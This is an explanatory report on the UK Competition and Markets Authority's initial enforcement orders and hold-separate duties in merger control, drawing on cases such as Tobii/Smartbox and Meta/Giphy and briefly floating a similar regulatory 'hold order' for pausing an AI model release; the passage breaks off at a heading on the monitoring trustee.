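# CMA initial enforcement orders and hold-separate duties in UK merger control, and their use as a model for pausing an AI launch

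## Why UK merger control needs a power to freeze

Merger control is the branch of competition law that lets a public authority examine company mergers and block, change or undo harmful ones. In the United Kingdom that authority is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), acting under the Enterprise Act 2002. Early in an investigation, the CMA can make an initial enforcement order (IEO) under section 72 of the Act to stop the companies from combining their businesses until it has decided whether the merger is harmful. The central duty in an IEO is to "hold separate", which means that the acquirer may own the business it has bought but must let it run independently and at arm's length.

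Most countries have less use for an order of this kind because their law makes companies wait before they merge. UK law lets companies merge without waiting, so the CMA uses IEOs to keep the businesses separate while it investigates.

### A regime that lets companies close first

In most other countries with merger control, companies planning a large enough deal must notify the competition authority and wait for its decision. Lawyers call such a regime "suspensory" and the waiting period a "standstill". In the UK, notification is voluntary and the regime is non-suspensory, so the parties may complete the deal (transfer the shares and pay the price) before the CMA clears it, even during a review. The UK's note for the OECD's *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022) describes the UK as one of the few jurisdictions that work this way.

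The case for letting companies judge for themselves whether a merger needs clearance is that most mergers harm nobody. The CMA's *Interim measures in merger investigations* (2025) argues that this gives companies flexibility and puts fewer obstacles in the way of plainly harmless deals. CMA staff looked at about 600 transactions in the year to March 2021, according to the UK's note to the OECD, but the CMA carried out only 45 phase 1 reviews (its first-stage investigations) in calendar year 2020 and 46 in 2021. A company that wants some reassurance without a full filing can send the CMA a short briefing paper on why the deal is harmless. If the CMA replies that it has no further questions, it can still change its mind, but it does so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis in the UK chapter of Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

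In return, the acquirer carries the risk. The CMA has a duty to track mergers that nobody has notified, and it can investigate any that meet one of the Act's tests, which are based on the companies' UK turnover and their share of the supply or purchase of particular goods or services. It has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth inquiry, counted from closing or from the day the material facts became public, whichever is later. There is no penalty for failing to notify, but the company may have to sell what it bought, possibly at a "fire sale" price, which is why lawyers writing in Chambers prefer to call the regime "ignore at your own risk". The CMA will not normally count the acquirer's losses on such a sale as a reason against ordering it. *Mergers* (2025), the CMA's guide to procedure, points out that the buyer could have made the purchase conditional on clearance.

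A substantial share of the mergers the CMA reviews have already closed. Completed mergers accounted for 16 of the 45 phase 1 reviews in 2020 and 9 of the 46 in 2021, and the CMA took action to remedy eight completed mergers in 2020 and four in 2021. These deals are not a fair sample of mergers in general, because the companies notified some themselves and the CMA called in others. But when the CMA investigates a completed merger, it quite often has to remedy it.

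BT's takeover of TalkTalk shows how quickly a merger case can move. On 5 October 2026, the trade magazine Mobile News reported that BT, a telecoms company, had already bought the consumer and wholesale businesses of TalkTalk, a smaller broadband provider, out of insolvency (*Govt steps in as BT takes over TalkTalk to protect customers*). Two days later, the CMA barred BT from combining its operations with TalkTalk's while it investigated (Law360, *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*). Unusually, ministers had intervened on public interest grounds, as they can in some mergers, and by 20 October they had given the rescue what Law360 called a free pass (*Virgin Media Owners Ask CMA To Revisit UK Fiber Biz Deal*).

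The freedom to close has exceptions. Once a merger has gone to an in-depth inquiry, the acquirer may not buy further shares in the target without the CMA's consent. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, companies the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status", a label for the most powerful digital firms, must also report certain purchases worth £25 million or more before closing them. Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026) classes that duty as suspensory. Parliament has therefore added a small automatic standstill to a regime that otherwise has none, but only for the handful of companies whose deals it trusts least.

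### From first review to forced sale

The CMA investigates in two stages. Phase 1 lasts up to 40 working days and usually follows a preparatory period in which the CMA gathers the information it needs. In Phase 1, the CMA decides whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger has caused, or will cause, a "substantial lessening of competition" (SLC) in a UK market. An SLC means that rivalry between suppliers falls enough to leave customers worse off, for example through higher prices or poorer service.

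If the CMA finds no such prospect, it clears the merger. Otherwise it must refer the case to phase 2, a step known as the reference, though it may decline where the market is too unimportant, the benefits to customers outweigh the harm, or a planned deal is too uncertain to justify a reference. The companies can also avoid a reference by offering "undertakings in lieu", binding promises that fix the problem, such as selling one of the overlapping businesses. They have five working days from the CMA's decision to make the offer, and the CMA normally has 50 working days to settle the terms and accept. The offer must come from the companies because the CMA cannot impose a final remedy at phase 1.

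In Phase 2, a longer and closer inquiry, an Inquiry Group drawn from a panel of independent experts appointed by a government minister decides whether an SLC is more likely than not, which the CMA defines as a chance of more than 50%. If the group finds an SLC, it must decide on a remedy. It can prohibit a planned merger, accept or order changes, or make the acquirer in a completed merger sell the business. After such findings, Meta had to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and the Swedish company Tobii had to sell Smartbox, a British maker of communication aids for disabled people. Neither acquirer had notified the CMA of its deal.

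In May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill, which would give the CMA's own board a role in Phase 2 decisions and allow more time to agree remedies early. The outline of the Bill in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, includes no change to the power to freeze a merger, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright warns in *Pushing ahead* that the outline omits some of what ministers had proposed.

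The freeze matters because, under this timetable, the CMA reaches a firm view on whether a merger is harmful only at the end of phase 2. If the acquirer has spent the months before then integrating the two businesses, that view may come too late to be of use.

### Why an order to sell can fail

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell appointment software to dentists, and most practices in the country use one or the other. Alder buys Birch in January and does not notify the CMA. By Easter it has moved Birch's engineers into its own teams, copied Birch's customer records into its own sales system, and told Birch's customers that their product will shut down in the summer. Meanwhile, a dentist has complained to the CMA, which opens phase 1 in February, refers the case in May, and orders Alder to sell Birch in November.

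Ordering Alder to sell Birch to a new owner does not give the dentists back the working competitor they lost in January, because little of Birch is left to sell. Alder still has Birch's name, perhaps an office lease, and code that nobody has updated since the spring. Some of the engineers have left, and the rest now know Alder's product and have little reason to join a firm without customers. The dentists have moved their bookings to Alder's product and retrained their receptionists. Alder can hand over the customer records, but its sales staff will still know what each of Birch's customers was paying and when each contract ran out.

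Lawyers call this the problem of unscrambling the eggs. The CMA can partly address it by requiring the acquirer to sell more than it bought, to restore the target's competitive strength, and cites its Giphy decision as an example. In Alder's case, that might mean adding some of Alder's own engineers and contracts to the sale. But someone has to separate these from a working business and find a buyer who can make them work, and Alder is in no hurry, since each month of delay is another month without a rival. The CMA acknowledges that acquirers in completed mergers may have weaker incentives to sell promptly.

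Without a power to freeze, the acquirers with most to fear from an investigation would also have the strongest incentive to integrate quickly, because the more thoroughly they have absorbed the target, the less a forced sale can achieve. A suspensory regime largely avoids this problem, since under one Alder could not lawfully have taken control of Birch before clearance. A voluntary regime needs some other protection, which is why the CMA calls its power to impose a freeze and punish breaches "the necessary corollary of having a voluntary regime".

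An order in February would have come while Birch still had most of its staff, its own records and a live product. It would also have protected businesses outside the deal. If a small third supplier depended on Birch's software and failed in the summer, no later sale would bring it back. Facebook, now Meta, brought a case over Giphy to the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), the specialist court that hears challenges to CMA merger decisions. In 2020 the CAT held that preserving the structure of the market means both keeping it possible to restore the merging companies to their old positions and preventing harm to other businesses during the investigation. The Court of Appeal upheld that view the following year.

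### Three measures and a confusing name

The CMA can freeze a merger with three instruments, which it calls interim measures. All three guard against "pre-emptive action", meaning roughly anything that might prejudice the investigation or obstruct a remedy.

| Measure | Stage | How it takes effect | Section of the Enterprise Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial enforcement order | Phase 1 | The CMA imposes it | 72 |
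| Interim order | Phase 2 | The CMA imposes it | 81 |
| Interim undertakings | Phase 2 | The companies offer them and the CMA accepts | 80 |

After the CMA refers a merger to phase 2, an IEO stays in force unless the CMA replaces it with an interim order or accepts interim undertakings. The CMA can also use either of these phase 2 instruments where it made no IEO. Once it has sent the companies a draft interim order, any undertakings they propose must amount to the same thing, so they gain little in substance by choosing undertakings. The CMA can use an IEO or interim order to make the companies reverse integration that has already happened, or soften its effects. It calls an order that does this an unwinding order.

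Interim measures last until the case ends, unless the CMA lifts them sooner. The case can end at phase 1, when the CMA decides not to refer the merger or accepts undertakings in lieu of a reference. If it goes to phase 2, it ends when the CMA settles the final remedy or, if the CMA finds no substantial lessening of competition (SLC), when it publishes its final report.

IEO stands for "initial enforcement order". Some sources, including Wolters Kluwer's *United Kingdom*, an early blog post on the CMA's use of these powers, expand it as "interim enforcement order". The mistake is understandable, since an IEO is temporary and belongs to a family called interim measures, but an "interim order" is a separate phase 2 instrument under section 81. A reader who sees "interim enforcement order" in an account of a phase 1 investigation can safely take it to mean an IEO.

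### What changed in April 2014

The present system dates from 1 April 2014. Before then, the Office of Fair Trading carried out the first review of a merger and the Competition Commission carried out the in-depth inquiry. Under section 71 of the Enterprise Act, the Office of Fair Trading could negotiate "initial undertakings" with the merging companies, so the terms of a phase 1 freeze depended on their agreement. Negotiation takes time, and delay after a merger has closed tends to favour the company that wants to integrate.

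The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 created the CMA and gave it the merger control functions of the Office of Fair Trading and the Competition Commission. It also repealed section 71 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which had allowed companies to negotiate initial undertakings at phase 1. The CMA can instead impose an order without negotiation, although it usually lets the companies comment on a draft. The 2013 Act also strengthened these orders, so the CMA can prevent integration, halt it partway or have it reversed. A company that breaks an order risks a penalty of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Meta paid £50.5 million for breaching the order that covered its acquisition of Giphy.

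Parliament left notification voluntary, so companies could still close a merger before the CMA reviewed it, but it made a freeze harder for them to resist. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, the CMA began by using its new power to make an order in every completed merger it investigated, though it often relaxed the terms afterwards. Its author wondered whether that was proportionate, given that most mergers raise no competition concern and that compliance costs money. This is a fair objection, and the problem follows from letting companies close first. A regulator that waits until it is sure of harm will often freeze a deal too late, so acting in time means acting on suspicion and freezing many deals that turn out to be harmless.

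AI developers can also generally release a new model in the UK without a regulator's clearance, and some releases may be as hard to take back as Birch would be to rebuild. An "AI hold order", modelled on the IEO, would let a regulator pause or limit a release while a body such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, examines it. Whether Parliament could create such a power depends on which parts of the merger system work only for mergers.

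## When and how the CMA makes an order

The CMA can freeze a merger only once it knows about it, and most companies have no duty to report their mergers, so CMA staff look for them. *Guidance on the CMA's mergers intelligence function* (CMA, 2025) explains that staff scan sources of information on mergers, talk to government departments and to other regulators in the UK and abroad, and welcome complaints of up to five pages from anyone worried about a deal. They take the most likely candidates to a weekly committee meeting.

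The CMA may then send the companies questions, typically in no more than two rounds, about their turnover, their shares of supply, where their businesses overlap and when the deal closed. It opens an investigation if it believes there is a reasonable chance that the case will meet the test for a reference to phase 2. That test requires only a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, so the CMA can open a case on fairly thin evidence. If the deal has not closed, the CMA usually lets the companies notify the deal themselves. Otherwise it sends them an enquiry letter, which is a formal request for information. If the deal has already closed, an IEO is likely to follow very shortly afterwards.

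The CMA is less inclined to intervene where a merger affects only global markets and other authorities are likely to fix any problem. It may tell the companies that it will wait and see, but it can change its mind until the four-month limit on referring a completed merger runs out. It changed its mind about IAG, the owner of British Airways, buying the Spanish airline Air Europa when it became clear that remedies agreed with the European Commission would not address the UK's concerns.

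### One working day to comment

Once the CMA decides it needs an order, it typically sends the companies a draft. They usually have one working day to comment, for example on which companies the order should bind. The CMA may allow longer if the deal has not closed. It will make the order without notice if it thinks this is necessary to stop the companies from doing something damaging in the meantime. In a completed merger, the order takes effect as soon as the CMA makes it.

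Companies have little room to argue about wording in a single day. In completed mergers the CMA almost always uses its standard template, and it handles objections through derogations, which are written permissions to do something the order forbids. It can publish some derogations on the same day as the order if the companies have supplied good evidence early enough. Otherwise, they must comply with the full template while the CMA considers their requests.

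The order can bind the acquirer, the target and the parent companies of both, including overseas parents. In September 2026, the CMA told the meat company ABP Food Group to keep its business separate from Dovecote Park's, and addressed the order to Dovecote Park's owner as well (Mishra, *UK watchdog issues ABP, Dovecote Park autonomy notice*, 2026). The CMA can also personally bind private individuals who control one of the companies, and cites the 2020 takeover of the supermarket chain Asda as an example. It is more likely to bind an owner who can act without a board of directors to restrain them.

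These timings come from the CMA's guidance of 2 January 2025, which is still current. The CMA's web page for it, *Interim Measures and derogations* (2025), shows no update after 23 January 2025. However, the CMA has since replaced the October 2025 version of its main guide to merger procedure, and where its guidance documents differ, the newer one prevails.

### What the CMA must show

Section 72 of the Enterprise Act, headed *Initial enforcement orders*, sets two conditions for making an order. The CMA must be considering whether to refer the merger to phase 2. It must also have "reasonable grounds for suspecting" either that two or more enterprises have, or may have, "ceased to be distinct", or that arrangements that would have that result are, or may be, "in progress or in contemplation". An enterprise is, roughly, a business or part of one, and two enterprises cease to be distinct when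 they come under common ownership or control.

The CMA therefore needs evidence that there is or may be a deal. A press release announcing the purchase would normally be enough. The CMA does not have to show that the merger is likely to harm competition or that it will probably refer the case. It also needs no evidence that the acquirer has started to integrate the target or intends to. The possibility of harm matters in practice because it influences which deals the CMA chooses to investigate, but Parliament did not make it a condition of the order.

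At this point the CMA may know little about the companies beyond their announcements and one customer's complaint, so it could not prove that harm is probable without first finishing much of its investigation.

Section 72 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* originally covered only completed mergers. The reforms that created the CMA widened the power to its present scope.

The main restriction on the CMA is that it can use an IEO only to prevent "pre-emptive action". Section 72 defines this as action which "might prejudice the reference concerned", or might impede any step that the CMA's decisions on the reference may justify. The CMA's long, non-exhaustive list of examples includes closing sites, letting equipment or service deteriorate, failing to keep key employees, merging IT systems, dropping competing products and exchanging commercially sensitive information. The Court of Appeal interpreted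 "pre-emptive action" broadly when Facebook challenged the order over Giphy.

Because the Act uses the word "might", the CMA does not have to show that an action would actually cause damage. Suppose that Alder, the dental software company that has bought its rival Birch, decides not to replace Birch's chief engineer when she resigns. In February, nobody knows whether the CMA will order a sale of Birch, or whether a buyer would care about the engineer. Alder may honestly believe that the merger is harmless and that her job was unnecessary. But if the CMA did order a sale, her absence could make Birch harder to sell, and that possibility is enough under the Act.

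This puts the burden of caution on the companies. If Alder is unsure whether a step might count as pre-emptive action, it has to ask the CMA first, because the CMA will not grant a derogation for a step already taken.

To prevent pre-emptive action, the CMA can forbid particular steps, require the companies to carry on activities or safeguard assets, and appoint someone to run or supervise a business. In its guidance, the CMA commits to acting proportionately, but also to erring on the side of caution when companies ask it to relax an order.

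### How long an order lasts

An IEO has no expiry date and can begin well before the phase 1 timetable does. The CMA's case page, *Tobii AB / Smartbox Assistive Technology Limited and Sensory Software International Ltd*, shows that the CMA made its order in Tobii's takeover of Smartbox on 28 September 2018 and launched its phase 1 inquiry on 27 November. Tobii closed the purchase on 1 October 2018. Although phase 1 lasts at most 40 working days, Tobii remained under an IEO, and then an interim order, for more than 14 months, until the CMA made its final order on 19 December 2019.

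The CMA can release the companies sooner. Partway through phase 1, its staff meet internally to review the case. If they provisionally see no concerns with the merger, the CMA will typically revoke the IEO in full. If only part of the merger raises concerns, the CMA may release the rest, provided the parts are unrelated and the release would not weaken a later remedy. The companies can also ask for a change at any time. The CMA must consider the request as soon as reasonably practicable, but it expects compelling evidence that the risk of pre-emptive action has gone.

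Ministers can intervene in a merger on public interest grounds by issuing a formal notice. An IEO then lapses at the end of the seven-day period that begins when they issue it, unless they adopt the order as their own.

### Before, at and after closing

When the CMA investigates a completed merger, it normally makes an IEO, even if the acquirer has gained only limited control. The CMA allows two exceptions. The first is for companies with compelling evidence that there is no risk of pre-emptive action, which the CMA describes as very rare. This exception might apply where the target works in a heavily regulated industry and the acquirer would need many months of approvals before it could change anything important. The second is for mergers that self-evidently raise no competition concerns. A company is unlikely to persuade the CMA of this if the CMA opened the case on its own initiative,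 because CMA staff must already have thought there was a reasonable chance of a reference.

Orders are less common in anticipated mergers. Until a deal closes, the two businesses have different owners, and each owner has some reason to keep its own business healthy in case the deal falls through. The CMA looks for signs that the businesses have started to act as one company, such as joint negotiations with customers or a purchase agreement that lets the acquirer veto the target's commercial decisions. It also worries about loans between companies that do not normally lend to anyone, redundancies that would weaken either business, and a failure to give key staff a reason to stay.

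If the companies plan to close the deal during the investigation, the CMA can make an order in advance that takes effect on closing. It made its PayPal order the day before PayPal closed its purchase of iZettle, a Swedish payments company, on 20 September 2018. It made its Tobii order three days before Tobii closed its purchase of Smartbox. Such an order leaves no unprotected period after closing, but the CMA has to hear of the deal in time. The CMA's mergers intelligence staff identified the Tobii deal, which had not been notified, according to a case summary by the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2019).

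### Why a phase 1 order rarely stops a deal from closing

Even when the CMA makes an IEO before closing, it does not usually forbid the acquirer to close. At phase 1 it mainly wants to prevent integration, and a change of owner does limited damage if the target carries on competing independently. A routine ban on closing would also bring the UK much closer to a suspensory regime.

The CMA may take a different view if closing would itself be pre-emptive action, and it describes three situations in which this could happen:

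- Closing would directly cost the target its key staff, its managers or its ability to operate, for instance through the loss of customer or supplier contracts. This is likelier when the acquirer buys a collection of assets than when it buys a working business, which an order could preserve after closing.
- Closing would change either business significantly in a way that is difficult or costly to reverse. The loss of a regulatory licence is one example.
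- Closing would directly reduce competition. The two companies might, for instance, be bidding against each other for a contract that is central to the CMA's concerns.

The CMA gives the example of the French group Bouygues's takeover of Equans, a technical services company. In such cases, a duty to run the target separately after closing would come too late, because the damage would happen at closing.

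### The automatic bars at phase 2

The CMA refers a merger to phase 2 after finding a realistic prospect of harm. Two bars in the Enterprise Act 2002 can then apply without an order from the CMA. Section 77 covers completed mergers, and section 78, headed *Restrictions on certain share dealings*, covers anticipated ones. The CMA can consent to exceptions, but lawyers writing in Legal 500, a guide to law firms, report that it rarely does.

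| | Section 77 | Section 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of merger | Completed | Anticipated |
| What companies may not do without consent | Complete outstanding parts of the deal, make further arrangements as a result of it, or transfer ownership or control of the businesses | Acquire an interest in shares in a company whose business is part of the inquiry |
| What the bar fails to stop | Neglecting the target, or extracting its know-how and other sensitive information | Buying assets instead of shares, or buying shares under an obligation that the buyer took on before the CMA published the reference |

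The bars apply to conduct outside the UK only if the person concerned is a UK national, a body incorporated in the UK or someone who carries on business there.

They also apply only while no IEO, interim order or interim undertakings are in force, so they serve mainly as a fallback. Suppose that, in an anticipated merger, the CMA makes an IEO at phase 1 that forbids integration but lets the acquirer close. The order normally continues into phase 2, and while it does, the automatic bar on buying shares does not apply. If the CMA then wants to prevent closing, it has to act itself.

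The CMA can prevent companies from completing a merger until the case ends if it thinks they may do so during phase 2 and that this could prejudice the inquiry or a remedy. It is most likely to use this power after a provisional or final finding of harm. When Reckitt Benckiser was buying the K-Y brand, the CMA published its phase 2 report and then accepted undertakings from both companies not to complete the deal until it had settled the remedy. The CMA sometimes lets a worldwide deal complete under interim measures and safeguards, which are likely to include a monitoring trustee, an independent firm that checks compliance. It cites Iron Mountain's purchase of Recall, a rival in document storage, as an example.

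In completed mergers, the CMA normally seeks interim measures at phase 2 as well, because an acquirer can do a lot of damage without breaching section 77. If Alder stopped updating Birch's software and studied its price list, it would not be completing the deal or transferring control of anything, but it would still weaken Birch as a competitor.

### When the order comes too late

Facebook closed its purchase of Giphy on 15 May 2020, and the CMA made its IEO on 9 June. For the 25 days in between, no order prevented Facebook from integrating the two businesses. The automatic bars did not apply either, because they take effect only after a reference. The gap can be longer, since the CMA may not notice a small deal until well into the four months it has to refer a completed merger.

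The CMA can address such gaps with an unwinding order, made under section 72 at phase 1 or section 81 at phase 2. It must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the companies have, or may have, taken pre-emptive action. The order must aim to restore the position that would have existed without that action, or to reduce the action's effects.

The CMA can order companies to undo their integration even if they have broken no rule. UK merger law does not in itself forbid them to integrate before the CMA makes an order, although the general ban on anti-competitive agreements still applies. An unwinding order is therefore not a punishment, but a company that integrated in good faith can still have to pay to undo the integration. If a company integrates in breach of an order, the CMA can both fine it and make it reverse the breach.

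When it makes an order, the CMA asks the companies what they have already done that the order would have prohibited, and what integration they have planned. It typically expects to unwind integration that affects how the companies compete or how independent they seem to customers and suppliers, such as dropping products, adopting joint branding or giving their sales teams the same contact details. It also expects to act if the risk of pre-emptive action would otherwise rise significantly.

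Companies can agree to reverse these steps voluntarily. In past cases, the CMA has required acquirers to repaint buses in the target's colours, to destroy customer lists or hand them to lawyers, and to replace a finance director who had left. Repainting a bus fully reverses the change, but destroying a customer list does not remove what a sales manager remembers from it.

### Tobii and Smartbox

The CMA made its first unwinding order during an investigation in February 2019, according to the law firm Jones Day's *UK Competition & Markets Authority Issues First Order Reversing Pre-Closing Integration* (2019). The order concerned Tobii's small acquisition of Smartbox. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq gives the agreed price as £11 million. Both companies supplied communication aids, including equipment that lets users control a computer with their eyes.

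The IEO took effect when the deal closed on 1 October 2018, but the companies had begun to integrate before then. On 15 August they had agreed that Smartbox would resell Tobii's products in the UK and Ireland, and on 29 August that Tobii would act as a distributor for Smartbox. Smartbox had also discontinued some products and halted research and development projects. An order that takes effect on closing does not by itself reverse such steps.

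On 21 December 2018 the CMA gave the companies temporary permission to keep operating both agreements until 25 January 2019, a period it could shorten or extend. The CMA's *Variation under section 81(5)(b) of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2019) reproduces the permission and its conditions. The companies could not use it for any wider integration, and they needed further consent before doing anything that would tie them to the agreements for longer, such as building up stock.

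The CMA referred the merger to phase 2 on 8 February 2019, then made an interim order on 18 February and the unwinding order on 28 February. As Jones Day describe it, the companies had to stop taking new UK orders under the reseller agreement and end the agreement once they had fulfilled existing orders. Smartbox had to accept orders for its discontinued products again and restart its development projects. In the CMA's *Directions issued on 28 February 2019* (2019), the inquiry's chair also directed Tobii to widen the monitoring trustee's mandate to let the trustee take any steps the CMA considered reasonable and necessary to make the companies comply.

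The CMA let some links between the two businesses remain. Its order allowed Smartbox to propose another way of obtaining Tobii's eye-tracking cameras, and on 27 March the CMA consented to a new supply arrangement. The same day, it narrowed its December permission to cover only Tobii's agreement to distribute Smartbox's products.

The unwinding order came more than six months after the companies signed the reseller agreement. Smartbox could restart its projects but not recover the lost time, and customers who had needed one of its discontinued products in the meantime had presumably bought something else. In August 2019, the CMA found that the merger harmed competition and decided that Tobii must sell Smartbox. Tobii challenged the decision and won on one part of its case, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding of harm in January 2020. Tobii completed the sale to CareTech Holdings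 on 6 October 2020, two years after buying Smartbox.

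## What an order forbids and how compliance is checked

The CMA's *Template Initial Enforcement Order* (2025) gives the standard wording for completed mergers, and its main duties fill about three pages. An order made before a merger closes can look much the same. For example, *Anticipated acquisition by Co-operative Group Limited of The Southern Co-operative Limited* (2026), which the CMA made in July 2026 for two retailers, repeats the template's duties almost word for word and adds a sentence allowing the companies to complete the deal.

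### Who has to obey

An order typically names the acquirer, the target and their parent companies in the UK and overseas, all of which must make their subsidiaries comply. When the caterer Aramark bought 90% of its rival Entier in January 2025, the CMA addressed its order to Entier and three companies in the Aramark group, according to the CMA's *Aramark Entier Notice of intention to make Final Order*. The CMA does not normally bind the seller once a deal has closed, unless the seller may keep some control over the target.

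Orders sometimes bind individual shareholders too. The CMA's *LDC / Green Label merger inquiry* (2026) records a January 2026 order against the French group LDC, the British company it had bought (which trades as Gressingham Foods), and two people who held interests in that company. The CMA revoked the order on 21 April, a week before it cleared the deal.

If the acquirer belongs to an investment fund, the CMA will typically name both the fund and the firm that manages it in the order. A private equity firm may own dozens of unrelated companies, so the CMA may limit some of the firm's duties, such as those on key staff and asset sales, to the company that overlaps with the target. The firm has to show that this company has its own management and enough money to operate during the review, that it is separate from the rest of the portfolio, and that the firm stays out of its daily running.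 Even then, the CMA is unlikely to relax the ban on integration.

Most of the duties apply to the acquirer's whole business worldwide, not only to the part that competes with the target. Suppose Alder, the dental software company that bought its rival Birch, also sells software to vets in Canada. Alder could not sell its Canadian division without the CMA's consent, even though Birch has never had a customer there. Only the duty to maintain the range and quality of goods and services is limited to the UK.

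The CMA has two reasons for making its orders this broad. First, it may later want the acquirer to sell part of its own business, alone or together with the target, and that part needs to be intact. Second, staff abroad can weaken competition in the UK. If Alder's engineers in Toronto merged the two companies' code, British dentists would lose a separate product, just as they would if engineers in Leeds did it.

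When the CMA consulted on its guidance in 2021, it received six responses, mostly from law firms and lawyers' associations. Some argued that binding overseas parent companies could seriously hamper multinationals for no clear benefit. The CMA replied in December 2021 that it investigates only a small proportion of mergers, and that companies can apply for derogations for businesses that do not overlap. Facebook had already failed in court with a similar complaint about the breadth of the Giphy order. The CMA's answer is reasonable about the final scope of an order, but the acquirer must still show which parts are safe to release, and the full order applies in the meantime.

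### One broad ban and twelve duties

The order opens with a general ban on pre-emptive action without the CMA's written consent. Such action includes integrating the two businesses, transferring ownership or control of either, and weakening either one's ability to compete independently. Twelve specific duties follow, but they do not narrow the general ban, so a company can break the order by doing something none of them mentions.

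Several of the duties keep the businesses apart. The companies must run the target separately and maintain its brand or sales identity. They may not integrate their IT, and the target's hardware and software platforms must stay essentially unchanged apart from routine changes and maintenance. Each business must keep its own customer and supplier lists, negotiate for itself and serve the contracts it has won. If a dental chain asks Alder for a single quote covering both companies' products, Alder must decline and let Birch make its own offer.

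Except in the ordinary course of business, the companies also may not significantly change how either business is organised or managed, or dispose of its assets. They must maintain both businesses as going concerns (able to carry on trading), with enough resources to develop according to their pre-merger business plans.

That last duty can force an acquirer to pay for competition against itself. Suppose Birch had planned to hire two engineers and launch a reminder service in the spring. Alder must make sure that Birch has the money to do so, even if the service will take customers from Alder. The companies can therefore keep changing under an order, provided they change roughly as they would have without the merger. The clause on platforms presumably covers the systems on which Birch runs its business, since a complete freeze on its software product would contradict the duty to develop it.

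The duties can conflict in a crisis. If Birch ran short of cash and Alder wanted to send in one of its own managers to rescue it, Alder would have to ask the CMA first, because the duty to keep Birch trading does not excuse a breach of the duty to keep it independent.

Integration that the companies completed before the order took effect does not breach it, but carrying out an earlier decision after that date might. The companies must tell the CMA about any such decision and seek its consent if carrying it out might breach the order.

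### The ordinary course of business

The exception for the "ordinary course of business" lets the companies keep trading without asking permission for every sale. The template defines the phrase as matters connected to the day-to-day supply of goods or services, excluding significant changes to a company's organisation and anything related to integration.

The CMA would not generally accept that ending a significant lease, making large-scale redundancies or selling assets that a business needs to compete is part of the ordinary course of business, even if the step is in the company's best interests. This applied to Electro Rent, an equipment rental company, when it ended the lease on its only UK premises. A sensible manager might well regard such a step as routine, so companies cannot safely rely on their own sense of what is normal.

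The template attaches the exception to the duties on organisation, assets and confidential information, but not to the ban on changing key staff. A company whose finance director leaves for ordinary reasons therefore still needs consent to appoint a replacement.

### Who counts as key staff

The template defines key staff as people with senior executive or managerial responsibility, and people whose performance affects the viability of the business. Under the CMA's guidance, this includes board members, top executives and anyone in charge of a whole product category, business function or global region. It can also include someone much more junior if the company's ability to compete depends on them. At Birch, this might be the engineer who designed the booking system, even if she manages nobody. In a merger of local businesses, it might be someone crucial to a single branch.

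The companies may not change key staff or transfer them between the two businesses, and must take all reasonable steps to encourage them to stay. The CMA's definition of a change includes hiring, dismissal and actions likely to drive someone out, such as a large pay cut. Filling a vacancy also counts, even if the previous holder left before the order began.

Companies may still engage recruiters, interview candidates and discuss possible redundancies at board level without consent. They generally need consent before they formally offer a job to a new member of key staff, notify employees that redundancy proceedings have begun, or materially change a key person's responsibilities.

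In the 2021 consultation, respondents asked the CMA to limit the definition of key staff to board members and executives, because many companies were including middle managers out of caution. The CMA declined and told companies to ask if they were in doubt. A list of job titles would be easier to follow, but it would leave out an engineer on whom a small company depends, who may be the person a future buyer most wants to keep.

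### What the companies may tell each other

The businesses may not share confidential information with each other unless strictly necessary in the ordinary course of business. The template's examples include meeting regulatory or accounting obligations, due diligence and planning for integration. Alder may therefore do some planning for a merged company but may not start combining the businesses. If the CMA prohibits the merger, each business must return the other's information and destroy any copies.

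The companies have to judge for themselves whether an exchange of information is safe, and apply for a derogation if it might be pre-emptive action. The CMA expects them to record what they share and why. They should send sensitive information only to named people who need it, and keep it from anyone who influences commercial decisions unless sharing it with them is strictly necessary. Recipients should sign non-disclosure agreements, and the companies should use physical and IT barriers to stop anyone else from seeing the information.

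The CMA allows the acquirer to receive the target's past revenue and earnings as totals, along with high-level balance sheets and cash flow figures. The acquirer should not normally see prices or margins for individual products, detailed costs, or the target management's commentary on the results. Alder could learn that Birch's revenue fell last quarter, but not which dentists had left or what the others were paying.

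### Signing for compliance every two weeks

The CMA normally requires the chief executives of both the acquirer and the target to sign a compliance statement every fortnight. In the Aramark case, the CMA set the first deadline for 8 April 2025, two weeks after it made the order. The Co-operative Group's first statement was due on 14 August 2026, 19 days after its order took effect.

The form takes the signatory through the duties one by one. It also has a space for material developments, which the companies must report to the CMA as they happen:

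- key staff joining or leaving;
- any interruption that stops a business from operating normally for more than 24 hours;
- substantial gains or losses of customers, or changes to their contracts;
- substantial changes in dealings with key suppliers.

If a company has any reason to suspect a breach, it must tell the CMA immediately and not wait for the next statement.

The CMA may let another senior person sign, such as the company's top lawyer, if they can bind the company and know enough about how it works. The signatory then counts as key staff, so the company needs approval to replace them. Knowingly or recklessly signing a false statement is a criminal offence, so the signatory has a personal reason to find out what colleagues have been doing.

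A chief executive needs a system for checking compliance to be able to sign the compliance statement honestly. The CMA expects each company to review every part of its business for compliance risks, give all staff guidance suited to their work, and train those most likely to break the order by accident. Managers should send written reminders, and someone should check regularly that the arrangements are working. The acquirer should normally tell the target's manager in writing which decisions he or she can make without asking. The companies should also review any contracts between them and disclose them to the CMA.

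The CMA will raise serious concerns about a company's plans, but it will not promise in advance that the plans are good enough. Respondents to the consultation complained that this made it hard to assess their risks. They also argued that the duty to take "all necessary steps" made companies liable however careful they had been. The CMA answered that companies know their businesses far better than it does at that stage, and that it can fine a company only if the company has no reasonable excuse for failing to comply.

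One weakness of self-reporting is that a chief executive can certify only what he or she knows. Another, in a completed merger, is that the target's chief executive may hope for a career with the acquirer. The CMA can require an independent monitor to address the first problem and an independent manager to address the second.

### The monitoring trustee

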